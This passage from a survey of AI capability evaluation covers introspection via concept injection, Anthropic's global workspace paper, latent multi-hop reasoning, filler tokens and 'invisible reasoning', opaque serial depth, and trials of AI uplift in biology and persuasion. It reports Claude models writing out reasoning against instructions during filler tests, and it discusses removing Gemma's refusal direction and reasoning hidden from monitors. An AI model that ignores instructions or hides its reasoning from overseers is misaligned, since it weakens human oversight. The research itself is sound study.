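Other teams have repeated the main experiment on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is less independent because Lindsey co-wrote it. In the table, the Qwen and Llama rows use the best layer for each measure, while the Gemma rows use a fixed layer and strength.

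| Model | Detected | Detected and named | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 in 100 | Lindsey |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 in 30 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 in 50 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% | Macar and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% | Macar and colleagues |

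The open models detected injections much more often than they could name the injected concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual without access to what it is. They think it sometimes names the concept correctly because steering a model towards a concept makes it talk about that concept.

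The results also show that an injection can itself cause false claims, which are a greater concern than false alarms on undisturbed runs. At one setting, Qwen reported a feeling of having hands in 29% of trials and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. The evidence that Qwen detects injections comes from the layers where it reported them in itself more often than it made any of these false claims.

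Another objection, from Singh and colleagues, is that "my activations were altered" and "something is odd" are true on the same trials in Lindsey's design. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often labelled these trials as injections. Even when given "manipulation through the text" as a third option, the models couldn't tell it apart from injection.

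*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting a disturbance inside the network already counts as introspective access, as long as the report depends on the disturbance, doesn't come from reading the output, and isn't a direct translation of the disturbance into an answer. The disagreement is partly about what "introspective" means. Singh and colleagues mention a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector gets too long. It would be a reliable detector, but few people would call it introspective. Some models do seem able to detect disturbances when told to look for them, but this is a much weaker claim than saying they can report on their ordinary processing.

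Research into how Gemma detects injections makes it less likely that the model is simply biased towards "yes". Macar and colleagues traced detection to two groups of components. The first group, soon after the layer where the injection is made, responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses a later group that otherwise produces the answer "no". The base model lacks this circuit. Another model, OLMo, has public checkpoints from each stage of training. Its ability to detect injections appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after fine-tuning on good answers alone.

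The ability also seems to be partly latent. Safety training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and removing the internal direction associated with refusal raised Gemma's detection rate by 53 points but also caused some false alarms. Adding a single trained vector to the activations raised detection of new concepts by 75 points without increasing false alarms. Such a vector contains only a few thousand numbers, so by the standards Donoway and colleagues set for fine-tuning, training it seems closer to eliciting an existing skill than teaching a new one.

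### The global workspace paper

Concept injection shows what a model can report about a state that researchers put there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) examines states the model produces itself. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning. The team looked for something with the same function in Claude models and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

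Its instrument, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how much a small change in the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ changes the final layer's vector at the same or a later token $t'$. The team averaged this over the tokens of 1,000 prompts so that connections specific to one context would have little influence. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into word scores in the usual way gives a ranked list of words. "J-space" is the team's name for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions, usually up to 25, can reproduce. It accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

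Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered 6. On 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

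The spider direction might also have contained the answer, 8. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer at different depths. The concept swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer.

The team then tested whether the swap has to be made in J-space or would work with any representation of the concept. They derived the concept's vector without the lens, split it into the parts inside and outside J-space, and swapped each part separately.

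| Test | J-space part swapped | Rest swapped | Rest swapped, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model was told to think of (target among top five words) | 59% | 5% | no effect |
| Questions with an unspoken intermediate step (target answer ranked first) | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The rest makes up most of the vector but has little effect, and that effect comes mostly from changing J-space later in the computation. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it identifies which copy of the information affects the answer. The connection with naming is partly a result of the method, since the lens selects directions for their effect on words, so the result for unspoken steps is more informative.

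The most useful test for interpreting probes used eight short passages in different languages. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" about as often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the text, or notice a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the activations changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence in it, so it must have had the information in some other form for these two tasks. A probe could therefore correctly detect "Spanish" in the activations, but a researcher would be wrong to infer that these two tasks depended on it.

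Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token similarly affected some tasks much more than others. In the heaviest version, Sonnet 4.5 scored about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging sentiment, but scored almost zero on questions with an unstated step.

Swapping one country, month, animal or number for another produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, and worked least often for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or the lens may fail to pick them up. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary by two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory. Anthropic invited it, and they wrote it during exchanges with Lindsey while the paper was still changing, so it is not an independent replication. Outsiders can apply the lens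 to open models, but they can't repeat the interventions on Claude.

### Earlier than prompts, or unused

Internal tests can reveal an ability before ordinary prompts do. In the clearest case, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on simple shapes that varied in features such as size and colour. They left out one combination, such as small blue circles, and asked for it at intervals during training. For a while, ordinary requests failed, but the model drew the right image if the researchers strengthened the colour in its internal representation of the request. Later in training, ordinary requests worked too.

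This result meets a stricter standard than a probe, because the model actually produced the image. Exaggerating the colour in the request had a similar effect, so it wasn't necessary to intervene inside the network. The intervention was ahead of ordinary prompting, but not of the best elicitation. The models were tiny and the data artificial, and nobody knows how often the same delay occurs in frontier models.

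Lederman and Mahowald found a similar case in language models when they examined trials in which Qwen and Llama denied detecting an injection. They converted the middle layers' vectors into word scores, as if those layers were the last, and found that the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials. The later layers then reversed this. On unrelated questions whose answer was no, the injection lowered the odds, so it wasn't simply making "yes" more likely whatever the question. A test that recorded only the answers would have counted all these trials as failures to detect.

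Nobody has yet intervened on the information that the tool-requirement probes detect, so these probes can't be grouped with either the image models or the Spanish passage. If steering the activations from "no outside information needed" to "needed" made a model start a web search, that would suggest the model can use the information. If a probe kept working but no intervention affected the choice of tool, the information would probably be a by-product of reading the request.

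Behavioural tests are still much better than probes or injections for finding abilities nobody has thought of, because a probe needs labelled examples of its target and an injection needs a concept to inject. Neither the players who got GPT-3 to multiply in 2020 nor the users who first noticed that GPT-4 could identify them from their writing had access to the model's activations.

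## Tests of reasoning without written steps

Researchers have tested whether language models can carry out several steps of reasoning without writing them down, both by studying the models' behaviour and by examining the network's internals. The 2022 results showed that models solve far more word problems when they write out their steps, but a model that benefits from writing may still manage a few steps without it.

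### Two-hop questions

A two-hop question depends on an intermediate fact that it doesn't state. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model has to identify John Lennon, called the bridge entity, and then recall that he married Yoko Ono. Testers check that the model knows both facts separately, then ask the full question and require an immediate answer. Press and colleagues found in 2023 that models often fail even when they know both facts, and called this the compositionality gap. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) still reports the gap, with models answering both parts correctly but the combined question wrongly in up to 18% of cases.

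Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They looked for signs that the model internally identified the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, and then for signs that it used its stored information about him. They found weaker evidence for the second hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later studies in which models retrieved the right bridge entity but their later layers often failed to use it.

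Correct answers are also ambiguous. Many web pages mention both *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, so a model could have memorised the association and named her without first identifying John Lennon. Nobody can reliably search an entire training corpus for such shortcuts.

### Invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, excluded shortcuts by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models on statements about fictional characters, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked two-hop questions, such as where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 sets of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn the task. The other 243 were for testing, and no training document directly connected the first character in these sets with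 the spouse's birthplace.

All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the individual facts and could usually combine them in a written chain of thought. Without one, they scored at chance. In the two open models, the correct answers were no more probable than answers shuffled between questions, so those two models weren't close to answering correctly.

One possible explanation was that the network stored the facts in the wrong order across its layers. A network runs through its layers once per token, so it has to look up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. If training put facts in layers at random, about half the pairs would be in a usable order, and accuracy should have been around 50%. Forcing the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones didn't help, and neither did training a middle layer to represent the bridge entity.

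The models did better than chance when both facts appeared in the prompt or in the same training document, so these results don't show that models can't reason in two steps internally. With a shared document, though, a model might learn to link Russ directly with Showing. The most convincing success came from mixing invented and real facts. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Over 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It couldn't have relied on a memorised link between the person and the answer, because the people were invented for the experiment.

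The model would have scored about 65% if it had always combined the facts it knew, but it combined them in roughly a third of cases. This shows that two-step reasoning occurs, but the ability is weak by Harding and Sharadin's standard of reliable success.

Nobody has established why one real fact makes such a difference. Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch in how the network represents the bridge entity, because it learns "Hay" as the answer to one question but must use it as the starting point for another. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports a related hypothesis, that a network must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without a chain of thought. This could explain the difference if pretraining stores well-known facts in several places and brief fine-tuning doesn't.

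A correct answer that the model hadn't memorised doesn't prove that it took two successive steps. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a one-layer network that answers new two-hop questions in an artificial setting through a shortcut linking the first entity to the last. The "spider" experiment in Claude is better evidence of two steps, because swapping the unspoken animal changed the answer.

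### Newer models and longer chains

Later models do much better on real facts. Ryan Greenblatt, the first author of the password-lock study, built a new set of questions for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He chose facts that people rarely mention together, and made sure that a model would score under 5% if it always gave the most common answer.

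| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each answer for it and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported. Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose to 52% when they used better-known facts.

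These results refute Leo Gao's January 2023 prediction that future models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. One of his test questions was to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models on chains of one to six facts, or "hops", from Wikidata. They removed chains with direct links between non-neighbouring entities, and tested each model only on facts it knew. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt contained the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, the models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions. They can therefore follow short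 chains when they see the facts, so their main difficulty with these chains is retrieving and combining facts from memory.

The number of hops is a poor measure of difficulty. The same models also received a prompt listing all the connections in a random network and had to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. They succeeded only 9–40% of the time. This task has many branches, and the model has to exclude points that are also one step away.

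The ability to reason without written steps seems to develop late under ordinary pretraining. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then gave them three birth years, three statements that each matched two people born in the same year, and a question. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better than guessing, scoring about 50% where guessing would score 33.3%, and most of that advantage disappeared after 500 tokens of unrelated text. In a smaller synthetic experiment, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard transformer answered almost no two-hop questions about bridge entities that were missing from its two-hop training examples.

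### Cutting the reasoning short in eleven languages

Another method lets a model write out its reasoning, cuts the text off early and forces an answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, did this in eleven languages with three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used 250 school mathematics problems, a set called MGSM, and harder problems from the AIME competition. A correct answer counts as latent reasoning if it hasn't yet appeared in the retained text. Their score is

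$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr,$$

where $r$ is the fraction of the reasoning retained, $a(r)$ is the model's accuracy at that point, and $g(r)$ is the share of correctly solved problems whose answer is already in the text. If accuracy is 60% halfway through and the answer has appeared in a fifth of those cases, that point contributes 0.48. The table gives results for the largest model.

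| Problems | Language | Average accuracy over all cut-offs | Latent reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | English | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| MGSM | Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| AIME | English | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| AIME | Swahili | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is weaker in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Telugu. But the share of accuracy reached before the answer appeared in the text was higher in Swahili (79%) than in English (71%, or 0.53 of 0.75). This suggests that the Swahili score is lower because the model got fewer problems right overall, perhaps because it understood them less well. The drop on AIME is different, because even in English only a third of the accuracy came before the answer appeared. The model apparently needs to write out more of its work on harder problems.

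The score also counts some written reasoning as latent. In the cafeteria problem from 2022, a model that has written "23 − 20 = 3" has only one addition left, but the answer 9 hasn't appeared yet. Accuracy with no reasoning text at all is a cleaner measure, and it was around 20% on MGSM in English, French and Chinese. Some of that accuracy may come from memorisation, as the team found partial memorisation of the problems.

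The correct answer became more likely across the network's layers in a similar way in all the languages, broadly matching the pattern in English. The model is therefore unlikely to use a separate reasoning mechanism for each language.

### Filler tokens and "invisible reasoning"

Filler tokens are fixed, uninformative text placed before the answer, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. They give a model more computation without letting it write anything useful, because the network processes every extra token through all its layers and can use the results when processing later tokens. In 2022, a row of dots did not improve LaMDA's performance, and Lanham and colleagues found no benefit in commercial models in 2023. Pfau and colleagues then showed that small models could learn to use filler, but only with special training.

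Recent models can use filler text without being trained to do so. In Greenblatt's tests, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. The early failures were therefore specific to the models of that time.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, July 2026) reports the largest comparison, which covered 13 models and 17 types of filler, including Fibonacci numbers, animal names, colours and random tokens. The three tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, working out nested arithmetic expressions, and counting the variables in a piece of code. Each task used the same 1,000 problems in every condition. In the main comparison, the prompt contained ten solved examples, with or without filler to match the condition, and the model had to answer immediately.

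They call the supposed cause "invisible reasoning", meaning computation that affects the answer but leaves no interpretable trace in the output. They give three criteria for it: performance improves with filler, the improvement depends on the filler's content, and different models benefit from different fillers. The third is meant to rule out the meaning of the words as the cause of the improvement. This table shows the effect of counting from 1 to 100 in seven of the models.

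| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
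| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Baherwani and colleagues put the largest gain at 13 points, and found no significant gain for some models, such as GLM-5. Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on arithmetic is unreliable because, when asked to produce the filler itself, the model wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its outputs, against instructions. The team discarded these outputs, and the remaining problems were probably easier. The same problem affected Opus 4.5, which scored 67% when it wrote out reasoning in 61% of outputs, and 57–58% once the team prevented this. With so many combinations of model, task and filler, a few gains will also be due to chance, so the team gives more weight to effects that recur.

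The results meet all three criteria, but none of the criteria requires reasoning. Qwen3.5-397B shows the problem with the second criterion. Its multiplication score was 90.6% without filler, about 92% with Fibonacci numbers and zero with animal names. The filler's content clearly affected the score, but the animal names had made the model write at length instead of using the short answer format. "Invisible reasoning" was therefore still a provisional name for the effect.

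Repeating the filler word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's multiplication score by 8.9 points, compared with only 1.6 points when the filler came before the question. This difference would be expected if the model uses the filler to work on the question, because the model's processing at each token can draw only on the text up to that point.

### Looking inside the filler

Baherwani and colleagues then examined Qwen3-235B on a variable-counting task, where filler made of animal names helped it much more than filler made of Fibonacci numbers. They patched activations from the animal-name runs into the Fibonacci runs, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the gap between the two scores each patch recovered. Patches in layers 0 to 30 recovered more than 90% of the gap, a patch at layer 50 recovered 54%, and patches from layer 70 onward widened it slightly. Patching a single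 token had almost no effect, so the effect is spread over the sequence. Probes on the filler's activations predicted the right answer up to 70% of the time with animal names and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing.

High recovery in the early layers of the filler is only weak evidence that the model works on the problem there, because nearly any explanation would lead us to expect it. An activation at layer 0 contains little more than the identity of its token, so patching there is almost the same as putting the animal names back in the text. The decline after layer 30 is more informative, because it suggests that the information the rest of the network uses from the filler has already been transferred before layer 70.

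A masking experiment on multiplication tested the explanation more directly by preventing the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question. Without solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with counting as filler and 60.7% with masked counting. The gain was small, but it was larger in further runs with a lower baseline, where the scores were 41.8%, 47.2% and 48.8% respectively. With the mask in place, the model can't have used the filler to work on the question. The filler may instead have changed the positions of later tokens or how the model distributed its attention.

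*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found the opposite in other models and tasks. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% on systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?". On questions that required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the gain was only three points, but the intermediate values were readable in the activations. The first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the activations usually contained both numbers but not their sum.

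They then copied the filler's stored keys and values, which later tokens read, from the run on one question, the donor, into the run on another. Both questions required adding the same number, but to different facts. The donor question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible outputs, and came first 13% of the time. So the filler contained information about the particular question that the model used, though other information evidently still had a large influence on the answer.

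The two studies are compatible. A model can use filler to work on the question, as in DeepSeek V3, but filler can also help for reasons unrelated to the question, as in Qwen3-235B. "Invisible reasoning" describes only the first effect, and a higher score alone doesn't show which one occurred. Masking the question from the filler in DeepSeek V3 would be a good further test. If the model's gain on the equations comes from working on them in the filler, most of the gain should disappear.

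### What one pass can compute

Theorists have also asked what a network could do without a chain of thought, however well it was trained. The model passes information through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token. With a longer input, it processes more tokens in parallel, but the number of successive steps stays the same. A written chain of thought adds steps because the model feeds each new token back through all its layers.

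He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn this into a bound on accuracy. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach on it. Their Necessity theorem covers any replacement for the chain that doesn't depend on the chain's content, including filler:

$$\text{accuracy with the chain replaced} \leq \text{ceiling}.$$

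A network run a fixed number of times is a circuit of fixed depth. Filler tokens add width but no depth, so they can help only with work the network can do in parallel.

The main example is the group $A_5$, which can be pictured as the 60 rotations that leave a regular icosahedron looking the same. The task is to find the single rotation equivalent to a long sequence of them. The order matters, and the obvious method is to update the result after each rotation. For long sequences, the highest possible accuracy is the guessing rate of 1/60, or 1.7%, although for circuits that can count, this depends on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

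Small transformers trained on the task behaved as predicted. With a chain, they solved every sequence of up to 128 rotations, but replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a template cut their scores to 1.5–1.9%. Models trained without a chain could follow only a limited number of rotations, which grew quickly with depth, from about 8 with two layers to 30 with four and 110 with eight.

The results for large models are harder to connect to the theorem. Given the same problem in words, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of four-rotation sequences with its full chain, but no Qwen3 model exceeded 3% with filler or no chain. If a two-layer network can follow eight rotations, the theorem can't explain why a much deeper one fails at four. The Qwen models did just as badly on two related groups whose ceiling is 100%. They probably never learned to do the task in one pass, or couldn't read the long prompt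 accurately enough. Replacing the chain with filler also lowered four models' scores on MATH-500, a benchmark of ordinary mathematics, by 52 to 60 percentage points, but nobody knows the ceiling there.

Such theorems describe inputs that grow without limit, and some say nothing about inputs of realistic size. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a proof that a network with $L$ layers fails at certain chains of functions whenever

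$$H d p \leq n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads in each layer, $d$ their size, $p$ the numerical precision in bits and $n$ the length of the input. With 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit precision, the left side is 65,536. Even for a single layer, $n$ would have to be about $10^{77}$ before the theorem applied, and each extra layer makes the required length vastly greater. The two- and three-hop successes are therefore compatible with the theory, since a network with dozens of layers has room for a few successive steps.

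A more practical measure is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, used a stricter definition and found that opaque serial depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in open models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of GPT-6 Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

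If depth has grown as slowly in other closed models, most of the rise in two-hop scores since GPT-4 must come from better use of the available layers. Scores could then rise again without any change in architecture. The depth figures can't show how large that rise would be, because they count elementary operations, and nobody knows how many of those a model needs for one hop.

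## Trials with people

Some suspected abilities can't be measured from a model's output or activations alone, because they are effects on people. Testing whether a model can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker requires assessing the beginner's work, and a model's high score on a biology exam is at most a reason to run that test. Similarly, testing whether a model can change people's political opinions requires measuring those opinions.

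### How a randomised trial works

In a randomised trial, chance decides which participants get the model and which don't. Any other difference between the two groups is then also due to chance, and researchers can calculate how large such differences are likely to be. If researchers just gave a model to a hundred beginners and counted the successes, they wouldn't know how many would have succeeded anyway. If they compared people who chose to use a model with people who didn't, the first group might do better because they were keener.

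The measured effect of a model depends on the comparison group. Suppose 30% of beginners succeed with a model, 25% with the ordinary internet and 5% with no help. The model adds 25 percentage points compared with no help, but only 5 compared with the internet. The internet is the better comparison for judging misuse, since people without the model would still have it.

Researchers choose the main outcome in advance, and often register it publicly, so that they can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A trial with five independent outcomes and no real effect would have about a 23% chance of at least one significant result.

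### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran between June and August 2025. It had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, which used harmless stand-ins and together modelled the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. After giving everyone four hours of training in using language models, Active Site randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

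The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from. This also protected the trial when the team lowered the standard for one task after the sessions had ended, because nobody making that decision could see which group it would help. The 25 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions stayed in the main analysis as failures. Removing them could have made the groups differ again, for example if struggling participants were more likely to leave one group than the other.

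The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people did so in the group with models (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%), which gives a ratio of

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79,$$

with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The hypothesis that the models would help novices complete the sequence was therefore not confirmed.

The team planned the trial on the assumption that models would raise the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. The counts give a rough 95% interval for the true difference of 10 points worse to 7 points better, so the assumed gain of 21.6 points is very unlikely under these conditions. But the models could still have doubled a low success rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

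Because of this, they also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks, and estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals share an upper limit by coincidence.) If the statistical model's assumptions are right, an average effect much above 2.6 times is unlikely, but a doubling, no effect and a modest decrease all remain possible. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

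The best single result for the models was on growing cells, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended regularly, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. A team free to choose its main outcome after seeing the results could have made this the headline. The benefit may still be real, since the group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks, more people reached the step with models than without. The steps aren't independent evidence, though, because someone who never starts a task misses all its steps.

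The result surprised people who had relied on benchmarks. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had on average expected 27% of the group with models and 12% of the internet group to finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the result. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the result may not fully explain the change.

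### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, with four preregistered experiments, 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with an AI model arguing for the proposal, a person arguing for it, or an AI model chatting about something non-political. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person.

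The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, each had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour. The table shows, in points on the 100-point scale, how far each group moved opinion compared with the non-political chat and how much further AI moved it.

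| Human persuaders | Number | Conversations | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 1,081 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All five of AI's leads were statistically significant, which supports the hypothesis that AI can out-persuade experts in text. The row for coached debaters uses only AI's results from that experiment. Measured the same way, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their own improvement of about one point was not significant.

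The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). According to the paper's summary, AI was more than three times as effective, but that ratio is less certain than the difference because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

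Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for the cause of AI's advantage. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the models were limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups and conditions, this number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

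The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information a model can deliver. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects, and the link with factual claims is a correlation. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since counting only accurate claims predicted the effect less well than counting all claims.

The effects had mostly faded when the team contacted participants again in September 2026, in a follow-up it hadn't preregistered. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their opinions, five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The team detected no lasting effect on donations.

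The study also tested people under conditions that suit a language model. Everyone communicated by text with a stranger. The persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply, and the team disabled pasting to keep out AI-generated text, which also stopped them from pasting in prepared passages. A canvasser at someone's door, or a friend, might be more persuasive. Participants were also paid to stay in the conversation, unlike voters.

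### Who operates the model

These two studies are too different to show that models are good at persuasion and bad at biology. The persuasion study had thousands of opinion ratings, while the biology trial's main outcome depended on nine successes. The studies also differed in who had to get the model to perform. In the persuasion study, Hackenburg's team wrote the models' instructions, so the people being persuaded needed no skill with AI. The team used a strategy from its own earlier research. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes that research, in which the AI Security Institute and several universities tested 19 models on over 76,000 participants.

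In the laboratory, the novices had to do the elicitation themselves. Such trials measure a model's capability combined with the participants' ability to use it, as one of the trial's leaders notes in an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although pictures of an experiment might have helped a model find what was wrong. A trial can therefore leave much of the elicitation gap unclosed. Its result is a fair measure of what untrained people can do with a model today, but it may underestimate what they could do after a few months of practice or with better software.

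Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

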